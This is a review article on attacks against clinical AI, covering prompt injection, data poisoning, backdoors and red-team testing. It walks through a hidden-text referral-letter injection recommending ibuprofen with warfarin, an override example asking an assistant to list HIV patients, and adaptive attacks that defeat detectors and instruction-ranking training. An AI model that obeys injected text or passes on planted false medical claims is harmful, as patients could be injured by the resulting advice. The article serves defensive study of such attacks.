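# Adversarial robustness requirements for clinical AI: prompt injection, data poisoning and red-team testing

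## How a deliberate attack differs from an ordinary data error

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help with diagnosis, treatment, documentation or advice to patients. All such software makes mistakes, and developers have established ways of counting them. Adversarial robustness is a separate measure of how well the software works when someone is trying to make it fail. An attacker might alter a scan slightly so that a model misreads it (an adversarial example), add text to a model's input to change its answer (prompt injection), or corrupt the data a model learns from (data poisoning).

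Research on these attacks started in computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against worm-detection software, and 2008, against spam filters. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) credits Finlayson and colleagues with the first systematic account of such attacks in medicine, in 2019. They covered radiology, genomics and clinical risk models, and showed that an attacker with partial knowledge of a model and its data could succeed with changes too small for a clinician to see.

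### Kinds of clinical AI, and where outside data enters

An image classifier takes an X-ray, a pathology slide or a photograph of skin and returns a label or a score, such as the probability of pneumonia. Developers train the model on thousands or millions of images with correct labels. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A hospital then uses the model on new images that nobody has labelled.

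Outside data enters a clinical model as images during use and as data from contributing sites during training. There can be hundreds of these sites. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) list hospitals, outpatient clinics, imaging centres, pathology laboratories and monitoring devices in patients' homes in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. If a hospital keeps retraining a model on its own recent cases, the model's inputs later become training data.

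A language-model assistant reads text, and sometimes images, and writes an answer. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, mention medical scribes, which reduce the work of writing notes, and triage tools in emergency departments. A company first trains a general model on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. The same company or another one then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Few health-care developers can afford the first step, so many adapt a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face. The clinical product may inherit a fault from the web text, from the fine-tuning examples, or from a model that a stranger has tampered with and uploaded.

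When the assistant is in use, outside data reaches it through its context, which is everything the model reads before it answers: the developer's instructions, the user's message, the patient's record and, in a system with retrieval, documents that the software looks up. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of these systems to a design in which instructions and data arrive through the same channel. The model should treat a sentence in a referral letter as information about the patient, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that it will.

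An agent is a model with permission to take actions, such as booking appointments, ordering tests or preparing changes to a medication list. After each action, the software adds the result to the context and the model produces the next step, so outside data keeps arriving while the agent works. If the agent writes something false into the record, every person or program that later reads the record receives it too.

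### Mistakes nobody planned

Many failures of clinical AI are unintentional. A tired clinician can label a malignant lesion as benign, and the error enters the training set. A model trained at one hospital can lose accuracy at another with different patients and scanners (population shift). A language model can record a plausible dose that is not in the chart.

Errors of this sort can be frequent. *From model failure to system harm* reports that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%) at 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, and that 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, which suggests that injuries can't be inferred directly from a model's outputs. None of these errors involved an attacker, and a hospital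 would have to distinguish an attack from errors like them.

Ordinary data errors occur at a rate that depends on the data and the model, and nobody chooses which patients they affect. An attacker can choose both the target and the timing. A fraudster alters only the scans that go with their own claims, and an insider can target a single group of patients. Someone who has planted a backdoor (a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger) can wait to use it until testing is over and the product is in daily use.

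A deliberate attack and an ordinary data error may look the same in a single record. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classes deliberately mislabelling training images as an attack, called label flipping, but each flipped label is indistinguishable from an accidental error. The pattern across records differs, because accidental errors scatter or cluster in hard cases, while planted labels cluster where the attacker wants the model to fail. Abtahi and colleagues argue that hospitals' quality checks, which target accidental errors, catch mislabelling and technical faults but miss deliberately crafted samples. They also argue that a model deliberately made to fail one demographic group could be mistaken for one with a familiar bias. The NIST taxonomy excludes ordinary inaccuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, likewise lists malicious use as something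 to test separately from missing inputs, corrupted inputs and population shift.

### Average risk and adversarial risk

Write $x$ for a case, $y$ for the correct answer and $m(x)$ for the model's output. A loss function $\ell$ scores each output; in the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average risk is the expected loss over ordinary cases, drawn from the population $D$ in which the hospital will use the model:

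$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m(x),y)\big]$$

With the simple loss this is just the error rate. Adversarial risk puts an attacker inside the brackets:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N(x)} \ell(m(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here $N(x)$ is the set of altered versions of the case that the attacker can produce, and "sup" stands for the largest loss in that set. Adversarial risk is therefore the average loss over ordinary patients when the attacker makes the most damaging change available in each case. Because $N(x)$ includes the unaltered case, adversarial risk can never be lower than average risk, and it can be much higher.

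Both formulas follow Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They point out that a model with low average risk may still do arbitrarily badly on any given case, which matters where a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable. The ideal measure would be the worst loss over the whole population, but nobody can search every possible input to compute it, so they use the worst loss in the neighbourhood of each case.

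For images, the neighbourhood $N(x)$ contains every image within a small distance of the original $x$, with the distance chosen so that the correct answer stays the same. Text has no equally natural measure of distance, so the tester of a language-model assistant has to describe $N(x)$ in words, for instance "any paragraph added to an outside referral letter". A robustness score means little without that description.

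The risk of ordinary error can differ greatly from the risk of deliberate attack. Suppose a developer runs a model on 3,000 randomly chosen cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3/3,000. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the ordinary failure rate is below about 0.1%, a respectable result for many purposes.

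Now suppose the model also has a hidden fault triggered by a certain odd phrase, which turns up by chance in one ordinary case in ten million. A random sample of 3,000 cases has only a 0.03% chance (3,000 / 10,000,000) of containing the phrase, so the test would almost certainly miss the fault. The developer would need about 30 million cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least once.

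The fault adds at most one failure in ten million to the average risk, so the 0.1% bound still holds for randomly drawn cases. But an attacker who knows the phrase types it into every case they care about, and the failure rate in those cases may be 100%. If the changes in $N(x)$ include adding the phrase and it works on any patient, the adversarial risk is close to 1.

Enlarging a random sample is far too slow a way to find bad inputs. The tester has to search for them, as in a red-team test, where people or software play the attacker with permission. Such a test measures the loss only on the inputs that the chosen attack finds, so its result is at or below the true adversarial risk. Uesato and colleagues showed that the gap can be large by attacking published defences for image classifiers with a stronger search. One defence's accuracy fell from 75% under the original style of attack to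 0% under the new one. The images were everyday photographs rather than medical scans, but a clinical system's good score may likewise reflect only a weak attack.

### Attackers and what they can reach

The set $N(x)$ comes from a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The NIST taxonomy is the common vocabulary for writing threat models. Its current edition, from March 2025, is voluntary guidance. It separates predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from generative ones, such as language-model assistants, and classifies attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

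Attackers have four kinds of goal. An availability attack makes the system slow or useless. Goh and colleagues give the example of someone who repeatedly requests an excessively detailed report on the same scan until other users cannot access the system. An integrity attack makes the model produce the wrong output that the attacker wants. A privacy attack extracts patient data or details of the model. Misuse, which applies only to generative systems, means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model's answers.

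An attacker's capability depends on whether they can access the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, the input at the moment of use, or only the ordinary query box. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds the documents and web pages that the model will fetch. Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the system, including the training data, through gray-box, where they know part of it, to black-box, where they can only send queries and see the answers. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but testers use white-box attacks to find the worst case. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, since an attacker can train a substitute, develop an attack on it, and try that attack on the real system.

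Medicine has its own cast of attackers. The table is a sketch of the most plausible ones.

| Attacker | What they may want | What they can change | What they probably know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, such as a radiology technician or records clerk | Sabotage, harm to a particular group, private gain | Images, notes and feedback that later become training data | The general type of model |
| Supplier, or someone who has broken into one | A hidden fault in many hospitals at once | The model's parameters, its training data, its code | Nearly everything |
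| Fraudster | An approved claim, a passed screening | The scans and documents they submit | Little beyond the answers they get back |
| Seller of a product | A recommendation | Web pages, links, marketing text | How public assistants behave |
| Patient | A prescription, a faster appointment, curiosity satisfied | Their own messages, history and uploads | What any user can see |

Abtahi and colleagues regard the insider as the most realistic source of poisoned data, because the job gives access to it. Their insider has no access to the model's code or training servers and needs none. In their supplier scenario, a poisoned medical model reaches 50 to 200 institutions at once. In another scenario, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics as patients over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted histories, which AI scribes accurately enter into the record. They estimate the cost at 50,000 to 200,000 dollars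 but have low confidence in the scenario. Money is the plainest motive for an attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* gives the example of a fraudulent insurance claim that gets through because a model scores its risk as low.

### Attacks on record

Criminals and states do attack health care. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,214 records of techniques that 44 hacker groups, malware families and campaigns used between 2017 and 2024. Most of the actors are ransomware gangs and state-sponsored groups, and the 2024 intrusion at Change Healthcare affected 192.7 million people. But these are break-ins to computer networks, and the paper notes that threat models for clinical AI rest mainly on laboratory demonstrations rather than recorded attacks. It argues that the same intruders could reach clinical AI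 with the techniques they already use. That is plausible, but Rahi and colleagues inferred much of the link between those techniques and clinical AI themselves, and they show only that intruders have the opportunity, not that any have used it.

Outside medicine, people have made real attempts to fool machine-learning systems. Vassilev and colleagues cite the face-recognition service ID.me, which counted more than 80,000 attempts to get past its identity checks in the second half of 2020. The people behind them used masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures to try to claim unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and showed no sign of using the elaborate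 optimisation described in the research literature, so real attackers may well prefer simpler methods.

The cases closest to clinical AI involve sellers and private individuals. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of links in email traffic and found about 50 distinct hidden prompts from 31 legitimate companies, at least one of them a health service. The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, so that a user who clicked one also sent their assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, which worked better on some assistants than on others, and reported no harm to a patient.

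A plaintiff suing the New York Bariatric Group hid instructions in tiny white type in a court filing, telling any AI that read it to take his side. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that the judge revoked his right to file electronically. Hiding the instructions took no technical skill, and a patient could do the same in a letter that a clinic's AI assistant will read.

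The Chinese broadcaster CCTV staged a test with publicly sold software. An industry insider invented a smart wristband, the "Apollo 9", and spread false reviews of it. China Media Project (2026) writes that the preparation took hours and that several chatbots were recommending the device three days later. Its supposed features included "quantum-entanglement sensors", according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). Nobody was treating an illness with the wristband, but a seller of supplements would have the same tools.

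None of these accounts reports a patient injured by an attack on a clinical model. The medical evidence consists of demonstrations. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* used simulated settings with no clinician overseeing the answers, and Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios are projections, not documented incidents. So there is good evidence that such attacks can work, but almost none about how often anyone tries them on patients.

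The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that clinical AI is safe. Catalogues of network intrusions would not be expected to include an altered scan or a doctored referral letter, and a poisoned model's mistakes resemble ordinary errors. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run a backdoored system for 6 to 24 months before anyone noticed. They describe the estimate as expert judgement, and there is no real case to check it against.

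## Prompt injection through conversations, records and retrieved documents

Prompt injection is probably the easiest attack to attempt on clinical AI. The attacker only needs a way to get text into the model's context, and does not need access to its parameters or training data.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Before each answer, the clinical software joins the whole context, instructions and documents alike, into a single sequence of tokens, $t_1$ to $t_n$. The model then calculates the probability of every possible next token, given the whole sequence so far:

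$$P(t_{n+1}\mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Any token in the sequence can affect the result, whoever wrote it, and the calculation has no separate input for commands.

Developers try to distinguish their instructions from other text by putting special tokens around each part of the context and training the model on examples in which it obeys the developer and ignores stray commands in documents. This makes the right behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it, because the examples cover only some of the wordings an attacker might try.

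Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. A visitor could type a command into a website's form, and if the site pasted the form's contents into its own database command, the database would run it. Engineers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no equivalent fix, so *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) concludes that in health care, someone who tampers with stored data, an old kind of attack, may now be able to give instructions to the model that reads it.

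A strict separation would also interfere with ordinary work. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) lists requests that clinicians typed into a record-search assistant. One clinician asked it to fill in an uploaded questionnaire from the patient's record, and another asked it to follow a template. Both tasks require the assistant to follow instructions in a document, so its developer can't tell it to ignore all such instructions.

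### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and puts the hostile text in their own message. Goh and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a poorly secured assistant to ignore its instructions and list every patient diagnosed with HIV.

In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the malicious text into something the assistant will read later, such as a web page, an imported note or a guideline. They can also hide it in invisible characters, file metadata or an image, as *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* describes. The user is honest, and the attack harms them or their patient.

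Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce output its safety training should prevent, typically by presenting the request as fiction, role-play or teaching material. Goh and colleagues treat it as related to prompt injection but distinct. A jailbreak defeats the model's own restrictions, while an injection replaces the developer's or user's wishes with the attacker's, and one message can do both. A clinic can limit jailbreaks and direct injections by controlling who logs in and screening what they ask. Neither measure does much against an indirect injection, because the user is a legitimate clinician making an innocent request.

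### A referral letter from an outside clinic

Suppose a clinic refers a 71-year-old woman to a hospital for a knee operation. She takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Someone with access to the clinic's letter template has added a false claim that a new protocol recommends ibuprofen for pain in patients on warfarin. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

The hospital receives the letter as a PDF. Its software extracts the text and files it with the patient's outside documents. Extraction usually discards fonts and colours, so a sentence in tiny white type, like the one in the New York court filing, would look like the rest of the letter.

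The surgeon then asks the assistant to summarise the patient's history with attention to surgical risks, a request that closely matches one in *Real-World Adoption*. The software gathers the relevant documents, including the letter, into the model's context. The model writes a summary that recommends ibuprofen after the operation "per protocol", and the surgeon may never open the letter.

If the surgeon pastes the summary into her own note, the claim appears to come from a more credible source. One clinician in *Real-World Adoption* told the assistant to use only notes by physicians and advanced practice providers. That restriction might have excluded the original letter but would allow the surgeon's note.

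An injected document can only work if the software fetches it, so the chance of a changed answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer changed}) = P(\text{text reaches the context}) \times P(\text{answer changed} \mid \text{text in the context})$$

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises most tests of indirect injection for placing the hostile text directly in the context, which measures only the second factor. The first factor may be small for a false web page, which competes with many others, but it is probably close to 1 for a recent referral letter in one patient's record. The medical experiments below all measure the second factor.

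### False text that reads like medicine

The sentence added to the letter is a claim rather than an instruction, and the model treats it as medical evidence. Goh and colleagues define prompt injection as input that a model interprets as instructions rather than data, but a false claim can cause harm even when the model correctly treats it as data.

Medicine is harder to protect from prompt injection than most fields because a patient's record is full of recommendations from people the reader has never met, and a useful assistant has to take them into account. A malicious instruction can blend in with these recommendations, whereas a command to forward the reader's inbox looks out of place in a newsletter.

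Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested a system in which several language models discuss a clinical case. In one example, the system recommended the preventive drug zidovudine for a newborn exposed to HIV, but recommended reassurance instead after the researchers added one note citing expert consensus. Existing defences stopped injections that gave the system an order, but notes citing consensus still succeeded in 31% of cases with one underlying model and 44% with another.

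Sakib and colleagues took cases in which a system had followed an injection and asked the same model to check the injected text against the patient's findings. The model rejected the text in 84–89% of these cases. A model can apparently judge a claim correctly in isolation and still be swayed by it while answering a different question.

The source a claim is attributed to can also affect whether a model accepts it. In a *Lancet Digital Health* study, researchers gave 20 models false medical claims, in some cases by inserting one false recommendation into a real discharge note. One of the researchers told HealthExec, in *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, that the wording of a claim mattered more than whether it was correct. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, appeals to authority made the models more likely to accept a claim,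 while most other fallacious arguments made them less likely to.

An attacker can also mislead by leaving something out. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 simulated hospital cases. For each case, a model received two guideline excerpts, one authentic and one altered, and had to choose the more trustworthy. The models chose the altered excerpt in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions; guessing would have given 50%. They did worst when the altered excerpt had a drug warning removed, choosing it 61.7% of the time. The rate was 43.8% when the altered excerpt contained an overt command to prefer it. A guideline with a missing warning may contain no false sentences, so a filter that looks for suspicious text would not detect the change.

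Those two breakdown figures are rough, because the counts for the different kinds of alteration add up to 12,002 decisions instead of 10,500. The models also picked whichever excerpt came first 72.7% of the time, so they were right in 82.3% of cases when the authentic excerpt came first and in 36.7% when it came second. Many failures therefore seem to come more from the order of the excerpts than from persuasive content. An attacker who can get a document to the top of the search results could exploit this.

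### Injecting text into a conversation

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) reports the experiment that most directly measured harmful advice. In its 12 scenarios, a simulated patient consults a chatbot and an attacker wants the chatbot to recommend something unsuitable. The recommendations sought included red ginseng for a patient with rectal bleeding, oxycodone for a tension headache, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

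Each dialogue had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, and at the third turn the patient asked for treatment. The researchers' software added the attack text to that request. In the milder scenarios, the text used the patient's details to make the product seem suitable. In the extremely harmful ones, it cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines. Lee and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made an unsafe or contraindicated recommendation at the fourth turn. The patient then asked about safety, and the researchers checked whether the recommendation persisted at the sixth turn.

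They ran each of the 12 scenarios three times on each of three small commercial models, for a total of 108 attacked dialogues, and ran 108 control dialogues without an attack. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%), while the models made unsafe recommendations in 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). It succeeded in every attacked dialogue with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

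The manipulated recommendation persisted to the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues (69.4%). The rate was 86.1% for Gemini, 83.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 38.9% for Claude. Asan Medical Center's press release *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026) wrongly puts the rate above 80% for all three. The attack explains only part of the persistence, at least for opioids. The bad advice was present at the sixth turn in 18 of 36 attacked opioid dialogues, but 10 of 36 controls also contained mildly inappropriate opioid advice by then.

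The paper seems to have swapped its figures for two levels of harm. It reports success in 33 of 36 extremely high-harm dialogues and 42 of 45 high-harm ones. But it lists five extremely high-harm scenarios and four high-harm ones, each run nine times, which makes 45 and 36 dialogues respectively. The six failures confirm the swap. Three were Claude's refusals of thalidomide, an extremely high-harm scenario, and the other three came from two high-harm cough scenarios. The rates should therefore be 42 of 45 (93.3%) for extremely high harm and 33 of 36 (91.7%) for high harm. The percentages barely change, but the 91.7% in the abstract belongs to the high-harm group.

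A more serious limit is that the 108 dialogues repeat only 12 scenarios, and all three models were small and fairly old. In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, this time with software that simulated malicious code in the patient's browser. The code added hidden instructions to the patient's first message before it reached the model. The attack worked in 5 of 5 runs each on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 4 of 5 on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models made no unsafe recommendations in the control runs. In the one run where the attack failed, Claude began to use the injected content and then corrected itself.

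Even if an attack succeeds in all five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends down to about 48%. Every run also used the same scenario. The test shows that the attack can work on flagship models, but gives only a rough idea of how often.

The choice of attacker is also open to question, because malicious code that can rewrite an outgoing message can usually also rewrite the page. The code could replace the chatbot's answer with a recommendation for thalidomide, and no improvement to the model would prevent that.

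Injection would still give this attacker some advantages. The model supplies fluent replies to follow-up questions that the attacker did not anticipate, and the provider's logs record the bad advice as genuine model output. Some attackers can also change a model's input without controlling the user's screen. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* studies such a setting, in which a malicious prompt sits between the developer's instructions and the user's input.

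The experiment is still good evidence about what models do once hostile text is in the context, but it is weaker evidence about referral letters. The hidden text was part of the patient's own message, and models learn to follow instructions from users, so the same words in an imported document might have less effect.

### One false sentence in a medical question

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, tested misleading text on a much larger scale. They took 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five datasets and had a language model write a false sentence in support of each wrong option, 48,889 sentences in all. Each model under test answered a question as written and then again with one false sentence added. The attack success rate counts only questions that the model could answer to begin with:

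$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{questions right without the sentence and wrong with it}}{\text{questions right without the sentence}}$$

Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the attack success rate was 51.5%. In most of these failures, the model switched to the option that the false sentence supported. When Zhou and colleagues gave every option a supporting sentence, including a true one for the right answer, the attack success rate fell to 18.7%.

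| Model (reasoning setting) | Accuracy without added text | Attack success, one false sentence | Attack success, a sentence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 81.3% | 36.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (medium) | 75.6% | 39.9% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 83.5% | 65.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (medium) | 77.6% | 54.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 59.4% | 31.7% |
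| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 65.1% | 41.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 65.1% | 52.0% |

Medical knowledge gave little protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy on the original questions but one of the highest attack success rates, and MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, did no better. The effect of more reasoning varied by model. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to the medium setting cut its attack success rate from 39.6% to 36.1%, while moving Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from minimal to medium raised its rate from 37.5% to 54.0%.

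Claims attributed to the patient succeeded 18.5% of the time, compared with 65.2% for claims with no stated source and 69.5% for those attributed to a guideline, discharge note or senior doctor. A patient trying to mislead an assistant would therefore have a better chance by altering a letter than by arguing in the chat. But an official source didn't make claims more effective against every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro on high reasoning lost 94.1% of its correct answers to claims with an official source, while GPT-5.4 on medium reasoning lost 47.1%, fewer than the 55.1% it lost to claims with no source.

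Success rates also varied with the kind of falsehood. Invented exceptions and contraindications succeeded 64.1% of the time and false numerical thresholds 60.9%, but irrelevant clinical details that pointed towards a wrong diagnosis succeeded only 20.9% of the time. The ibuprofen sentence in the referral letter combines the two features that worked best, an official source and an invented rule.

Following such a sentence may not always be an error. Hospital protocols do sometimes differ from the textbook, and a junior doctor who read that a local protocol required a certain drug might well give it. Zhou and colleagues had 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers review a sample of 89 items. The original answer clearly remained the best one in 75 of them, and the added sentence was clearly false in 65. The panel didn't take the test themselves, so the study has no human rate to compare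 with the models'. But even if a false sentence would also fool a doctor, it is still dangerous when a model passes it on.

The same panel judged 34 of 89 attacked answers (38.2%) to be wrong, dependent on the false claim and capable of serious harm. This can't be the rate for attacked answers in general, because at least 75 of the 89 were wrong, a much higher share than the attack success rates of the three models that produced them (36% to 65%). The figure is better evidence of how harmful a misled answer tends to be than of how often one occurs. It dropped to 20.2% when the researchers counted only answers that both reviewers independently gave the worst rating.

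### Invented details in a patient's case

An attacker may also invent facts about the patient. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) used 300 simulated cases, each with one fabricated laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* lists some of the fabrications, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and "Helkand Disease", which one model described as a rare genetic disorder of the intestine.

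Omar and colleagues collected 5,400 answers from six models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the fabrication. Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. Setting the models to always give their most probable answer did not significantly change the rate, so randomness in the output doesn't explain the failures.

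The scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes this experiment as unlike real-world use because the researchers misrepresented the facts on purpose. That is a fair criticism if the experiment is meant to measure everyday accuracy, but an attacker would do the same. A bigger limitation is how the experiment defines failure. A model that writes a confident paragraph about serum neurostatin may still recommend the right treatment, so these rates can't be compared directly with the 94.4% in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The benchmark *MPIB* (2026) addresses this problem by scoring clinical harm separately from attack success.

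### Results on newer models

Newer models have not been consistently safer. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fabricated-detail test on GPT-5. The model adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. A protective prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, a far larger improvement than the six earlier models had shown on average.

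In the most recent tests, from October 2026, Sakib and colleagues ran part of MedMisBench on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model. On the hardest of the three subsets they used, one false sentence moved 36.7% of the model's correct answers to the attacker's chosen option. Zhou and colleagues had measured 49.4% on the same subset for its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. The lower rate may reflect real progress, although the two teams ran their models under different conditions. Sakib and colleagues also tried eight attacks of their own on ordinary licensing-exam questions. These succeeded 28.7% of the time against Qwen3.8-27B and 52.2% of the time against the older Llama-3.3-70B.

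The newest commercial models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all released in February and March 2026. Companies have since released several more generations, and these results don't show how well the newer models resist prompt injection. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out within weeks of each other but had different results, which suggests that a hospital would need to test the particular model and settings it plans to use.

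## Defences against prompt injection and how well they hold

Developers can defend an assistant by changing its input text, the model, the checks on its answers, or the actions it is allowed to take. Most published defences do well in their developers' own tests, which usually run a fixed list of known injections and count how many succeed. Adaptive attacks are harder to stop because the attacker designs or revises them with the defence in mind.

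Many defences look for commands, but a false medical claim contains none. Sakib and colleagues tested seven existing defences against both commands and false claims. In their licensing-exam experiment, mentioned earlier, each attack added a passage supporting a wrong option, chosen at random, to the end of all 591 patient records. Two of the eight attacks gave the model orders, and the other six imitated clinical material, such as an invented publication, a specialist's opinion or an alert from decision-support software. An attack succeeded if the system switched from the right answer to the attacker's option.

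### Warnings, delimiters and reminders

The simplest defences add words to the prompt. A developer can warn the model that the record may contain instructions, put delimiters (marker symbols) around the record, or repeat the task after the record (the "sandwich" technique). In Sakib and colleagues' tests, a warning lowered attack success against a single Qwen3.8-27B model from 28.7% to 20.1%, but only from 52.2% to 51.0% against Llama-3.3-70B. Delimiters made both models slightly more vulnerable.

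Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, none specific to medicine. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against sandwiching and a form of delimiter called spotlighting. A search program that repeatedly rewrote the injection, building on the most promising versions, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Safety reminders are a similar idea. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models cases with an unsafe request, such as ignoring an allergy alert or not arranging a follow-up blood test. Each model played a hospital staff member and chose between two unsafe actions and two safe ones. Some prompts added pressure, such as an order from a superior, and some added a reminder to verify or escalate anything that conflicted with patient safety. Across about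 10.1 million answers, the models made a harmful choice 16.6% of the time without the reminder and 10.1% with it.

*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the numbers from the later journal version, which used 501 variants of 50 invented templates and 100 cases based on real discharge recommendations. The reminder cut harmful choices from 10.6% to 7.2% in the invented cases and from 46.6% to 24.5% in those based on real recommendations. The effect was larger in the second group, but almost a quarter of the choices there were still harmful.

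The study did not test prompt injection. The unsafe request was openly given to the model as its task, with no hidden text and no attacker rewording it after a failure. The reminder also came close to naming the right answer, since the safe options included confirming an allergy and escalating for guidance. It would probably help less against a false guideline in a referral letter, because a model that accepts the guideline as correct would have no reason to escalate.

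Pressure from a superior had a small effect. Without the reminder, an order from authority raised the rate of harmful choices from 14.3% with no pressure to 16.0%. The preprint's figures are slightly inconsistent, because it gives 16.0% as the highest rate for any condition but 16.6% as the average.

### Detectors

A detector reads the incoming text and either flags the whole record or removes the suspicious part. Sakib and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that scores text as injected or not. It blocked both kinds of injected order every time, on every system, but had no effect on the six attacks that imitated clinical material.

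PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injected text, was the best existing defence overall, but 10–24% of attacks still succeeded against it. It flagged none of the misleading sentences from MedMisBench, the benchmark of false medical claims described earlier.

When PromptGuard 2 flags a record, the assistant gives no answer. This counts as a successful defence in the experiment, but in a hospital it would be a partial failure. An attacker could also disable the assistant by planting obvious commands in many records.

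Detectors are also weak against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues let their search program see each detector's verdict and confidence score, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four detectors and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, used a much weaker attacker, which saw only whether an injection had worked and had six rounds of rewriting. It still raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0% when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard and another detector, ProtectAI, also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

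### Models trained to rank instructions

Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama trained, as described earlier, to obey trusted instructions and ignore commands in documents. In medicine, attacks on it succeeded almost as often as attacks on ordinary Llama (48.9% versus 52.2%), and it was less accurate when not under attack (76.5% versus 83.2%). Such training offers little help against a false consultation note, which need not contain a command. Even for attacks that do use commands, Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign to 96%, from the 2% its developers had reported.

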